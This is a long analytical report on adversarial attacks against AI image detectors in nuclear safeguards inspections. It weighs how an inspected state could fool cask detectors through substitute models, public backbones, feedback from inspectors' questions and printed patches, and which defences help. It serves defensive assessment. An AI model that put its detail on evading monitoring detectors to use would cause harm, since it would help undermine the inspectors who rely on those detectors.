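A perfect checker would therefore provide a classifier that withstands every change up to ε/2, which nobody has built for realistic pictures without losing accuracy. The search could take impossibly long, so the argument doesn't rule out a useful checker. But a claim of near-perfect detection deserves as much suspicion as a claim to have built such a classifier.

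A checker also wrongly rejects some innocent pictures. If it rejects 1% of the 10,000 that a camera takes between inspections, someone has to look at another 100, which adds back some of the work the detector was meant to save.

### Adversarial training

Instead of screening the pictures, an inspectorate could make the model itself harder to fool. Adversarial training does this by including the attacker in the training problem:

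min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, y for the correct label of picture x, and L for the loss. The inner part finds the most damaging permitted change to each training picture. The outer part chooses the weights that minimize the average loss after those changes. This has the structure of an inspection game in which the attack is the state's best reply.

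In practice, nobody can compute exactly which allowed change to a picture would cause the largest error in a neural network of useful size, so adversarial training relies on an attack that searches for a damaging change. The search usually takes several steps for every picture, which makes training take much more computation, and the model learns to resist only the changes that the search finds.

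Training with a faster search for attacks can leave a network with almost no resistance to stronger ones. *SORA* (2026) compares fast training methods that use a single step, with a limit of 8/255. On a set of specialised medical images, a small network trained with an earlier fast method classified 74.86% of ordinary test pictures correctly but only 1.90% of those altered by a stronger attack, even though it had trained on altered pictures throughout. The new method reached 84.88% on ordinary pictures and 35.54% on attacked ones, so even this network misclassified nearly two-thirds of the attacked pictures.

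The second figure in each pair is the robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly after an attack has tried to change each one. Most researchers measure it with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the results of 186 hardened models from the main public ranking with those of unhardened models. The table gives the most robust model for each of three sets of pictures.

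| Pictures | Largest change to any value | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary accuracy of an unhardened model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 categories) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures, 100 categories) | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (everyday photographs, 1,000 categories) | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

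Hardening clearly works to some extent, but it makes models less accurate on ordinary images. On ImageNet, the most robust model makes more than twice as many errors on such images as the best unhardened one. Part of that difference comes from the design of the models. When Bunzel compared hardened models with unhardened ones of the same or a similar design, the hardened models were less accurate on ordinary images by an average of about eight percentage points on CIFAR-10 and nine on ImageNet. In daily inspections, such a loss would mean more false alarms and more missed casks, whether or not any state attacked.

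None of these figures is an estimate for a cask detector. A hardened one might do much better, because deciding between "cask" and "no cask" under a fixed camera is easier than choosing among 1,000 categories.

Robust accuracy is closer than ordinary accuracy to the worst-case figure that inspectors need, but it still isn't a worst-case figure. AutoAttack may miss a change that a better attack would find, so the true figure could be lower than the one in the table, but not higher. Robust accuracy is also an average over pictures, and a state could choose the picture. An attacker can cause the best ImageNet model to get wrong about a fifth of the pictures it would otherwise get right. If a state could choose among five scenes, each with an independent one-in-five chance of being vulnerable, there would be a 67% chance that at least one was vulnerable.

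### Whether larger and newer models have closed the gap

Larger models resist attack better, but the improvement is slow. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) measured how accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 grows with model size, the amount of training data and the quality of synthetic data. Its best model reached 74%. The trend suggests that accuracy would level off near 90%, and getting far beyond 74% by scale alone would take an impractical amount of computing.

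The test itself accounts for part of that ceiling. After showing people the attacked pictures that had fooled their best model, the researchers estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and a change of 8/255 sometimes alters one so much that it no longer matches its label. A fair target for the model is therefore about 90%, which still leaves a gap of about 15 points.

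The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison is only slightly better, at 75.28%. That figure may reflect where researchers have focused as much as what is possible, because the newest model in the ranking dates from 2024.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, against black-box attacks that made visible changes to pictures, such as overlaid geometric patterns. The attack success rate was about 13 percentage points lower with each tenfold increase in model size and about three points lower with each tenfold increase in training data. These effects partly overlap because the models with more data also tended to be larger. The best model failed on 10.3% of the pictures it had originally classified correctly. But the researchers used the same kinds of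 change on every model and didn't search for weaknesses specific to each one, so an opponent who did could expect to do better.

Newer models that describe pictures in words also have this weakness, which matters for tools such as the FatCat prototype, which links text to footage. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) attacked Qwen3-VL, a recent model that answers questions about images and video. Earlier attacks of this type had little effect when each brightness value could change by at most 4/255, so such models had seemed safe in that range.

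Zhang and colleagues designed a stronger attack, which they counted as successful only if the model named the false object, confirmed that it was there and denied that the real object was. With a limit of 4/255, the attack succeeded for 38.2% of image pairs. On video, it succeeded for 35.9% with a limit of 1/255, the smallest change that an ordinary digital picture can record. An older version of the model was about equally vulnerable.

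The conditions again favoured the attacker. The team knew the model fully, edited the files directly and did not require the changes to survive compression or resizing. Even so, the result is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on a model's clean record. The model appeared safe below 4/255 only because the earlier attacks were weak, and nobody could have known this until someone built a better one.

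### Certified robustness

A certificate avoids this problem because it is a mathematical proof that no change up to a given size can alter the model's answer. The usual method for large networks is randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to each of many copies of a picture, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that this works with any classifier, without modification.

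Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that a share p of the noisy copies come out as "cask". If someone changes the picture by δ, measured as a straight-line distance, the share is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution from the test of material unaccounted for, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The resemblance to that test is not a coincidence. In both cases the question is how far a shift of a given size can move the probability under a bell curve of known width. "Cask" remains the majority answer as long as the share stays above one half, which gives a guaranteed radius of

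R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

*Position* (2025) gives the general formula for more than two categories, which depends on how far the leading answer is ahead of the next. The program can only estimate each answer's share from a limited number of copies, so it uses cautious bounds on the shares, and the guarantee holds with a chosen level of statistical confidence.

The certified radius can be small. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and 99% of the copies are classified as "cask", then R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, contains about 150,000 values. A change of 0.58 spread evenly over them alters each by less than half a brightness step. A change of four steps to every value, the limit in the ImageNet tests, has a straight-line size of about 6.1, more than ten times the certified radius.

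More noise would give a larger radius if p stayed the same, but noise also hides the cask, so p falls. Certified accuracy, the share of pictures that the model classifies correctly with a guarantee of at least a given radius, drops quickly as the radius grows. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that an earlier method certified 69.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures at a radius of 0.5 and 29.2% at a radius of 3, with the size of a change measured as the sum of the changes to all values. Even the larger radius is only a quarter of a brightness step per value if the change is spread over the whole picture.

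Researchers can also analyse a network's calculations directly to prove that no input within the limit changes the answer. According to NIST, this method, called formal verification, has significant potential, but it requires a lot of computation and is difficult to apply to large networks.

NIST counts adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the three kinds of defence that have held up so far, but concludes that resisting evasion while keeping accuracy "remains an open problem". Short and colleagues reported in 2019 that they had found no reliable defence against a wide range of attacks, and they recommended against using machine learning where an adversary might tamper with its inputs. If an organisation had to use it there, they advised it to use adversarial training and to attack its own model first. The IAEA and Euratom have since introduced detectors in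 halls run by the operators they inspect, so the advice on adversarial training and attacking the model is now the relevant part.

### When the state can change the scene

There is good evidence for the first premise, that a learned detector has errors that can be found on purpose, in image models when the attacker knows the model and can edit the image file. A high score on routine footage is no evidence that a model lacks such errors, and the available defences reduce the weakness but don't remove it. However, an inspected state could control the hall being filmed more easily than the file, and the limits used in these tests were not designed for a hall.

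If an operator dims the lights by 10%, a mid-grey pixel value of 128 falls by about 13/255, which is outside the limit of 8/255. If the whole picture were that shade, the straight-line size of the change would be about 19, more than 30 times the certified radius in the example. The guarantee would still be valid, but it would not cover this change. It also would not cover a tarpaulin over a cask or a ladder in front of it. *Position* makes a related point in its subtitle, "Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security".

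Such changes don't have to be invisible either. Researchers require this mainly so that the correct answer stays the same, but a visible change can also preserve it, since a cask covered by a tarpaulin is still a cask. A state needs the picture to look unremarkable only if a person will examine it, and the detector's purpose is to choose which pictures a person examines.

Evidence from outside nuclear safeguards suggests that people do look for a detector's errors on purpose. NIST describes a commercial system that used image models to recognise fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images, without calculating gradients.

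Training a model to withstand one visible change may not protect it against others. Zimmerli and colleagues retrained three networks on pictures covered with geometric patterns. The retraining improved the networks' performance on patterns with a different structure but not on patterns in different colours. An inspectorate that trained its detector on tarpaulins of one colour could find that the training does not help with tarpaulins of other colours.

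The state also has less control over the image than an attacker who can edit the file and set every pixel exactly. It has to rearrange the hall itself, and the lens, lighting, viewing angle or image compression may spoil a finely calculated change. The changes it could make therefore only partly overlap with those the tests allow. A robust accuracy of 62% at 4/255 could be too low or too high for a detector facing such a state, and refining the pixel limit will not show which.

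## What the state would need to know about the model

In most of these tests, the researchers also had a copy of the model they were attacking. An inspected state normally would not have one, so the second premise is that it could learn enough about the detector in some other way. How much the state would need to learn depends on its goal.

### Hiding an event, raising false alarms or discrediting the tool

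To hide a diversion, a state needs the detector to miss a particular event on a particular day. If the attempt fails, inspectors have a flagged image of the diversion. The state would therefore want to know which scenes the detector misreads, or have a substitute model that makes the same errors. It would also want to know the inspectorate's threshold for flagging footage and how much unflagged footage people review.

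Flooding inspectors with false alarms takes much less knowledge. Everyone at the plant can guess what a cask detector looks for, and ordinary cask movements will set it off. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a Sandia study (Smith and Ingram, 2025), lists flooding a system with false positives among the aims of people who attack AI systems.

False alarms are a problem because real violations are rare. Suppose an inspectorate's detectors sort 100,000 events in a year, ten of which are part of a diversion. If the detectors flag 90% of those ten and 1% of the rest, inspectors receive nine real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes 84 hours. If the state's activities raise the false-alarm rate to 3%, the review takes about 250 hours, and only nine of the 3,009 alarms are real. Inspectors might respond by spending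 less time on each alarm or by raising the threshold, and either would make a diversion easier to hide. But the extra alarms would probably also make them ask why activity at the plant had increased.

To discredit the tool, the state would need an error that it can show to others. An operator may learn of a false alarm without access to the model, because an inspector asks about something harmless. A missed detection is harder to demonstrate, since the state would first have to find out that the detector had missed something. The state could instead fool a similar public model and publicise the result. This would prove little about the inspectors' detector, but it might persuade other governments.

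A state therefore needs detailed knowledge of the model mainly to hide an event.

### RAND's experiment on attacker knowledge

In a 2022 study for RAND, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues measured how much an attacker's knowledge matters. They considered an opponent who wanted to hide an object from American military sensors. They trained a simple network to 73% accuracy on the small pictures in the CIFAR-10 dataset, then attacked it under five assumptions about what the opponent knew. When the opponent was assumed not to have the model, they trained a substitute, altered pictures to fool it, and tested those pictures on the original.

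| What the attacker knew | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| The training data and the architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers) | 10% |
| The architecture only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

An attacker who knew neither the architecture nor the training data still cut the model's accuracy from 73% to 18%, compared with 8% for an attacker who knew everything. When the team blurred the pictures used to train the attacker's substitute model, to imitate an attacker with a different sensor, accuracy under attack rose only to 20%.

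The attack works on a model the attacker has never had because adversarial examples made for one model tend to fool others, which is called transfer. Models that learn the same task from similar pictures tend to rely on similar features. In the earlier example of a model with a million weights, the most damaging small changes shifted the score by 10 and random ones by about 0.01. Suppose a second model has weights of the same size, but only 60% have the same sign as the first model's. The changes calculated for the first model push the second model's score in the direction the attacker wants on 600,000 values and in the opposite direction on 400,000, for a net shift of 2. This is a fifth of the original effect but still about 200 times that of random changes.

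RAND's result is now mainly of historical interest. The team tested one basic attack, a single step along the gradient, on simple networks and a small public dataset, and warned that results would vary from case to case. They edited the image files directly, and the attack worked much less well when they tried printed patterns outdoors.

### Transfer between newer models

The same basic single-step attack does poorly against a newer type of network. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions, allowing each brightness value to change by up to 16/255 of the full range. They calculated the changes on ResNet-50, an older network that builds up a picture from small local patterns, then tested the altered pictures on other networks. One of these was a vision transformer,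 which divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate to one another. The single-step attack made the transformer misclassify only 11.9% of the pictures.

Taking repeated steps made the attack less effective against the transformer. The changes fooled ResNet-50 itself 99.6% of the time but the transformer only 7.5%, because they were too closely fitted to ResNet-50. The strongest attack avoids this by repeatedly varying the conditions under which it calculates the change, and it fooled the transformer 90.6% of the time. Adversarial training gave some protection, but a network trained this way still misclassified 60.9% of the pictures under the strongest attack and about 40% under the weakest.

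In these rates, an attack counts as a success if the model gives any wrong answer. This suits the aim of hiding a cask, because any wrong label will do as long as the detector doesn't flag the cask.

Results from other kinds of pictures and models vary widely. On medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports transfer rates of 91% to 93% for vision transformers and 76% to 79% for older networks. Attacking several substitute models at once reduced the advantage of having the real model to 1.1 percentage points, so an attacker may not need to guess the right architecture. *Vision Transformers* (2025) tested visible patterns, designed on older networks, meant to make a model overlook a person. The patterns succeeded between 40% and more than 99% of the time, depending on the transformer and its training.

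Knowing the type of model would help the state considerably if the model links pictures with text, as the FatCat prototype does. In *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026), changes calculated to fool one version of CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, also fooled another version about 84% of the time. They fooled ALBEF, which has a different design, only 32% to 50% of the time.

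An attack with a high average success rate can still be unreliable. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a given adversarial example would transfer to an unseen model. If each cask movement had a 90.6% chance of going unflagged and the outcomes were independent, the chance of ten movements all going unflagged would be 37%. The state might not know whether the outcomes were independent.

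### Detectors built on a public model

A state might not need a substitute for the whole detector. According to Casado-Coscolla and colleagues, the Joint Research Centre's trainer builds its detectors on a pretrained vision model, or backbone. Many backbones are publicly available. If the trainer uses one of these, a state that identified it would have all of the detector except the small classifier that inspectors train.

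Arakelyan and colleagues examined this situation with 352 models built on 21 public backbones, making about 20,000 comparisons between pairs of models. Their simplest attack ignores the added classifier and changes a picture so that the backbone's numerical description of it moves as far as possible from the original. Having the backbone helped an attacker at least as much as knowing every other detail of how the developers had trained the model. Models were most vulnerable when their developers had trained only the added layers. Attacks through substitute models worked less well on two specialised sets of pictures, one of pets and one of flowers, which is mildly encouraging for a cask detector.

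Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues used a similar attack in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) on a classifier built on DINOv2, another public backbone, and its accuracy fell from 96.3% to 0.1%. In a separate test, they retrained the whole backbone for the new task and then attacked it using the public version. Accuracy stayed at 92.4%. When they instead trained only small additions to the backbone, accuracy was 10.4%. Full retraining therefore protects well against someone who has only the public version, but it takes more computation, and probably more labelled pictures than an inspector could supply for each camera.

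The closest match to a yes-or-no detector comes from research on recognising AI-generated images. In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) attacked detectors that combine an unchanged backbone with a small classifier. Their attack did not use the classifier. They counted only pictures the detector had classified correctly before the attack.

| Backbone of the detector | What the attacker lacked | Attack success |
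|---|---|---|
| CLIP | The classifier | 100% |
| CLIP | The classifier and all but 200 of the training pictures | 98.5% |
| CLIP | The classifier, the training pictures and the way developers varied them in training | 70% |
| DINOv2 | The classifier | 56% |
| DINOv2 | The classifier and the backbone | 8–10% |

Changing the number of layers in the classifier made almost no difference to the attack's effectiveness. Training a separate classifier for each camera may protect a detector less than it seems to, because all the classifiers would share the backbone's weaknesses. But guessing the wrong backbone made the attack much less effective. Pulfer and colleagues also found that attacks rarely transferred between different backbones, and that it was hard to explain why some did.

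DINOv2's apparent resistance in the table may partly reflect a weaker attack. Musso and colleagues succeeded only 62% of the time even when they used the complete detector, whereas Pulfer and colleagues reduced a DINOv2 classifier to almost no correct answers. Musso's attack took 14 steps and Pulfer's took 50, though the two models also had different tasks.

All three teams edited image files. Pulfer and colleagues say their attack doesn't survive resizing or flipping the picture, so an operator couldn't simply reproduce it with objects in a hall.

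### What an inspected state could find out

A state has several legitimate ways to learn about the IAEA's tools. The IAEA lists support programmes from 23 states and the European Commission, including Argentina, Brazil, China, Japan and Russia. It names analytical tools that use AI among the 17 capabilities for which it most needs outside support. Support can include money, seconded experts, research and access to facilities for testing. Some of the people who help to build or test a tool will know more about it than has been published, but being on the list doesn't mean that a state has seen a model, let alone that it would misuse what it learned.

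Published papers describe the model's general design, and the operator has unlimited access to the scene, which RAND's imagined opponent lacked. The operator knows the hall, the casks and the camera's position, so it could probably collect realistic pictures to train a substitute model. The result for 200 training pictures suggests that it might not need many, although those pictures came from the detector's own training set.

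The detector's weights are harder to obtain. The IAEA has a secure network with no connection to outside networks, and inspectorates have no reason to give an operator the model made for its hall. A state could try to steal the model. Smith and Ingram think cyberattacks on AI systems are often more practical than calculated changes to pictures, if the attacker can get into the system. But a state that had broken in might not need a misleading picture, because it could try to alter the detector's results directly.

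The state also can't submit pictures to the model and see the outputs. Many black-box attacks depend on this, adjusting a picture slightly after each output. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) presents one that uses only a model's outputs and produces pictures that also fool other models, nearly as often as strong gradient-based attacks do. According to Arakelyan and colleagues, such methods have typically needed between 1,000 and 100,000 outputs to produce one adversarial example. A state that hosted a trial of the tool might see some results, but far fewer than that.

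### What inspectors' questions might reveal

Inspectors give some feedback when they ask an operator to explain an event. Any account of what a state would learn from this is an inference from how inspections work and is not based on published evidence.

If an inspector asks about an event, the state can't tell whether the detector flagged it, because a broken seal, a radiation reading or a person reviewing footage could also have prompted the question. If the inspector doesn't ask, the detector may still have flagged a picture that the inspector looked at and found nothing wrong with. The feedback is also slow. Even if each monthly inspection gave the state one clear yes-or-no answer, collecting 1,000 answers would take 83 years.

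A state might still learn something simpler, such as whether the detector usually misses one kind of scene. Suppose the state thinks there is a 50% chance that the detector misses a certain kind of harmless scene, and that inspectors ask about 30% of such scenes when the detector flags them and 2% when it doesn't. If the scene occurs once and nobody asks about it, the state should raise its estimate to 58%. If it occurs five times and nobody asks, the estimate should be 84%.

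Inspectors can reduce what their questions reveal by also asking about randomly chosen events that the detector did not flag. If they asked about flagged and unflagged events equally often, their questions would reveal nothing about the detector. They can also run a better model on stored footage years later, and the state can't withdraw that footage.

A state could thus probably learn enough to design an attack with a fair chance of working on edited images, but not enough to be sure it would work. Whether this uncertainty would deter the state depends on what it stands to lose. A 70% chance of success would be attractive if the state would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding, but if it would lose ten times as much, it would need a chance of more than 91%.

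### Whether to keep the models secret

Zhang and colleagues at RAND advise protecting both the training data and the details of how an AI system works, but experiments suggest that some details are much more worth protecting than others. In RAND's test, keeping everything secret raised the model's accuracy only from 8% to 18%, which would be of little use to an inspector. In the tests by Musso and colleagues, withholding the training details reduced attack success on CLIP from 100% to 70%, while attacks designed on a different backbone succeeded no more than about 56% of the time. The name of the backbone may therefore be the most valuable detail for an inspectorate to keep secret.

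The name of the backbone may also be hard to keep secret. Pulfer and colleagues compared 18 popular public backbones, few enough that a state could try them all or look for a change that affects several at once. Contractors, seconded experts and former employees may also know the name. If it leaked, the inspectorate might not find out, and would keep trusting a detector that had become easier to fool.

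An inspectorate could keep spare models and switch to one if it suspected a leak. RAND tried this by dividing the training data among three models. Each learned from less data, and their accuracy under a black-box attack was 10% to 12%, compared with 18% for the model trained on all the data. Training every spare on all the data, but with a different backbone, might avoid that loss of accuracy.

One argument for openness is fairness, since a government that has to answer questions because of a model's output will probably want to know how often the model is wrong and who checked it. Another, also an inference, is that safeguards depend on states accepting the results, and a state can more easily dismiss a finding from a tool that nobody outside the inspectorate has examined.

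Openness also helps people find weaknesses. When Wang and colleagues tested published attacks under the same conditions, several newer ones did no better than older ones, so even researchers who publish their methods can misjudge them until someone else checks. An inspectorate could easily overestimate its detector if it tests only against attacks its own staff know. It could get much of the benefit of openness, without giving the model to inspected states, by having outside specialists attack the real model under a confidentiality agreement, although each additional tester could leak it.

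An inspectorate could publish some facts that would help other governments judge the tool but give little help to anyone trying to fool it. These include the detector's purpose, its error rates on routine footage and the share of unflagged events that people review at random. The inspectorate could withhold the backbone, the weights and the thresholds. Publishing the error rates would also make it harder for a state to discredit the tool by pointing to a single mistake.

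## Whether altered objects and buildings would mislead image models

An inspected state that can't edit the camera's files would have to alter what the camera photographs, such as a cask, the hall around it or the roof of a building. The argument's third premise is that the state can produce misleading inputs through channels it controls. Attacks that edit image files don't establish this for images, because a pattern that fools a model as a digital file often stops working once it is printed and photographed.

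### Why a calculated pattern may not survive the camera

Researchers who attack image models in the physical world usually print an adversarial patch, a visible pattern calculated to mislead a model when it appears in the picture. The pattern can't be as faint as a change of 8/255 in an edited file, because the camera might not record it. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* that a pattern visible enough for the camera is hard to hide from people.

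A printer can't reproduce every colour a screen can show, but this seems to matter less than one might expect. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, limited their patterns to colours that a particular printer could produce. In simulation, this weakened the attack on some models and strengthened it on others.

Stronger light can erase a pattern from an image. Suppose a camera normally records two neighbouring parts of a pattern at brightness values of 180 and 220. If the light becomes 50% stronger and the camera doesn't adjust, the values would rise to 270 and 330. But the camera can't record anything above 255, so it records both parts as 255 and the difference between them is lost.

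Cameras record less fine detail from farther away. Suppose the points of a pattern are alternately eight steps lighter and eight steps darker than the surface around them. A camera close enough to the pattern gives each point its own pixel. From twice as far away, each pixel covers two lighter and two darker points, which average out to the shade of the plain surface.

A change of angle moves the pattern relative to the pixels. In the earlier example of a model with a million weights, the attack worked because the change to each pixel matched the sign of that pixel's weight. If the pattern shifts one pixel to the left, each change is multiplied by a weight it wasn't calculated for. When neighbouring weights are unrelated, the shifted pattern has no more effect than random noise. In real networks neighbouring weights are related, so the attack usually weakens more gradually.

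Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, in *Breaking the Illusion*, measured several of these effects with a printed pattern in a fixed indoor scene. The pattern stopped working when the room was bright enough to overexpose the picture, while a digital copy worked at every brightness. Under coloured light, the detector's average precision was 40% in the real room and 14% in a digital imitation of the same scene, so the imitation greatly overstated the attack's effect.

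Attackers can calculate a pattern to work on average over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions. This makes the pattern less fragile but weaker in any one picture. Shrestha and colleagues tested this trade-off on 24 simulated aerial pictures, using a model that marks which parts of a picture belong to a vehicle. Patterns calculated separately for each picture succeeded every time, even when limited to printable colours. A single pattern meant for all vehicles and altitudes succeeded in 42% of the same pictures. The researchers treat the perfect score as an upper bound rather than a realistic attack, because they tested each pattern on the picture it was made for.

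### RAND's drone and radar trials

Zhang and colleagues at RAND, who used edited pictures to measure how much knowing a model helps an attacker, also tested printed patterns outdoors. They drove a Jeep around a desert property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). The team then ran three detection models on the footage to find the Jeep. Each model was trained on a different set of images, and the team had full knowledge of all three.

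When the team added the patterns to image files, detection fell to nearly zero for every model. The printed patterns were much less reliable. In footage shot from about 100 feet (30 metres) up, they made models mark the Jeep as two objects. Above roughly that height they stopped working, because the camera could no longer resolve the patterns.

The study gives no success rate for the printed patterns, and the models were poorly suited to the scene. None had a category for Jeeps, two were trained mainly on images of towns, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a pattern. The trial is therefore better evidence that distance weakens an attack than that any attack would fail at a particular height.

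Zhang and colleagues estimated that a pattern might have to be at least as large as a football field to work at the distances from which military aircraft watch a target. They considered a pattern that large feasible only for targets that rarely move. Nuclear buildings don't move, so the size requirement is less of an obstacle for a state hiding a site than for an army hiding a vehicle.

They also pointed out that an attack on video has to keep working. Even if a pattern fooled the model in 99% of frames, at 30 frames a second the model would identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, assuming the errors were independent. Safeguards footage may give less protection. With one picture every ten minutes and the same error rate, a correct identification would take nearly 17 hours on average. If nothing in the hall moved, the errors would not be independent, and the model might make the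 same mistake in every picture.

The radar trial was a computer simulation. Radar images show how strongly objects reflect radio waves, and the team trained a model to find and identify military vehicles in them. The model's mean average precision was 57%. It fell to 32% when the team added simulated reflectors to the vehicles, and recovered to 56% after they retrained the model on images with reflectors.

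Retraining worked because the team knew what the attacker had done. An inspectorate would first have to notice the reflectors, but analysts can find them as bright spots without a machine-learning model and may want to investigate. The team also noted that some ways of interfering with radar can fool both people and models, so an attacker who could use them would have little reason to fool only the model.

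In a third trial, the team tested a model that identifies speakers by voice and is normally 82% accurate. A calculated attack reduced its accuracy to 70%, while two simple kinds of distortion reduced it to 56% and 32%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the calculated attack was designed for speech transcription, not speaker identification.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that ordinary methods of hiding something are often cheaper, more practical and more effective than attacks computed to fool a particular model. They could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected that researchers had reported only their best examples.

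### Physical tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks have worked better in the physical world, mostly at short range. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, report that wearing printed patterns hid people from detectors at 0.5 to 1.5 metres.

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, provide the most detailed figures. They attached printed patterns to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a binder, and took about 300 photographs of each. They had full knowledge of the model they attacked, a vision transformer. The attack succeeded in 45% of the photographs, but the rate depended heavily on the camera's position.

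| Distance from the camera | Angle under 15° | Angle of 15° to 45° | Angle over 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 metre | 63% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 metres | 61% | 49% | 67% |
| Over 3 metres | 25% | 20% | No figure |

The 67% figure doesn't fit the general decline with angle, but with only seven objects, one or two may have had a large effect on it. Yuan and Zhang also counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the particular wrong label they had chosen. A state hiding a cask could succeed with any wrong label, so its success rate could be higher.

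A common kind of simulation reshapes a flat pattern and pastes it into a picture. Its predictions differed from the results in photographs of printed patterns. For close views at steep angles, the simulation predicted a 60% success rate, but the printed patterns achieved 0.2%. For nearly head-on views from more than three metres, it predicted 14%, but they achieved 25%. An inspectorate that relied on such a simulation could overestimate the danger in one part of a hall and underestimate it in another.

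Results for aerial images are weaker and less consistent. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, filmed cars with printed patterns from heights of about 40 and 60 metres. They had full knowledge of the detector, which was an older design. Its average confidence score for vehicles fell to between 20% and 75% of the normal level, depending on the pattern and conditions. The arrangement that worked best in edited images did not work best outdoors.

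These figures are not success rates, because a detector misses an object only if its confidence falls below the threshold. Suppose a detector normally identifies a car with confidence 0.9, and the threshold is 0.5. If its confidence falls to 75% of normal, or about 0.68, it still flags the car. If its confidence falls to 25% of normal, or about 0.23, it misses the car. With a threshold of 0.1, it would flag the car in both cases.

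Woo and Lee also tested random patterns in edited images. With one arrangement, a random pattern reduced average precision from 56% to 20%, and a calculated one reduced it to 6%. Covering part of the car therefore accounted for much of the effect. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, an object without a calculated pattern also accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the attacks' apparent success against detectors that draw boxes around vehicles.

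Shrestha and colleagues detected no effect in a physical test with printed patterns. The result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 13.3%, so it doesn't rule out the 12.1% they had measured in simulation. In their simulations, however, the success rate against one model fell with height, from 69% at 19 to 30 metres to 4% at 50 to 63 metres.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports the same trend over shorter distances. With a printed pattern in view, a detector's average precision was 60% at close range and 85% at nine metres. Two defences that detect and neutralise such patterns also worked on the printed version. A third had done well on edited images but sometimes mistook people for patterns and removed them from the image. An inspectorate would therefore have to test a defence with real objects before relying on it.

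The very high success rates still come mostly from edited images. *Vision Transformers*, for instance, reports such rates for patterns that researchers pasted into pictures. None of the physical tests described here used a safeguards camera or a nuclear cask, so their success rates are not estimates for a storage hall.

### A fixed camera in a hall the state controls

The operator of a storage hall knows where the camera is and controls the lighting and the movement of objects, whereas RAND's hypothetical opponent couldn't choose the angle or distance from which a drone would film it. The state is therefore closer to an attacker who prepares a pattern for a single picture. Shrestha and colleagues found that this kind of attack always succeeded in simulation.

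Yuan and Zhang found something similar when they built three-dimensional computer models of 59 real scenes and moved a virtual camera around each one. Attacks aimed at a chosen wrong label succeeded most often near the view the pattern was made for, and success fell sharply as the camera moved away. Unlike a camera filming from a car or a drone, a fixed camera keeps the same view.

Inspectors could reduce this advantage by occasionally changing the camera's position or adding a second view. RAND's team suggests running detectors on enlarged and reduced copies of each picture, because a pattern that works at one size is unlikely to work at every size. A state that knew about the copies could try to design a pattern for several sizes at once, but that pattern would have to meet more conditions.

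A moving cask's distance and angle change even when the camera is fixed, and one flagged picture is enough to bring the movement to an inspector's attention. If the cask appeared in 20 pictures on its way across the hall, and a pattern had an independent 90% chance of fooling the detector in each, the detector would miss all 20 only 12% of the time. The true chance could be higher because successive pictures resemble one another.

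The attackers in the tests by Woo and Lee and by Yuan and Zhang also had the model they were trying to fool. A state would probably have to design its pattern using a substitute model, and the pattern would then have to work both on the real model and when photographed. If it met each condition half the time and the two were independent, it would work in only a quarter of pictures. Without access to the detector's output, the state couldn't check in advance whether the pattern worked.

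People might also notice the alterations. *From Vulnerability to Robustness* (2025), a survey of adversarial patches, argues that the patches' visibility matters little where people rarely look, as with remote cameras, and that attackers can disguise them as stickers, signs or graffiti. This is partly true of safeguards, because the detector is meant to reduce the number of pictures people examine. But inspectors also visit the hall and may know it well enough to wonder about a new sign or an oddly painted cask.

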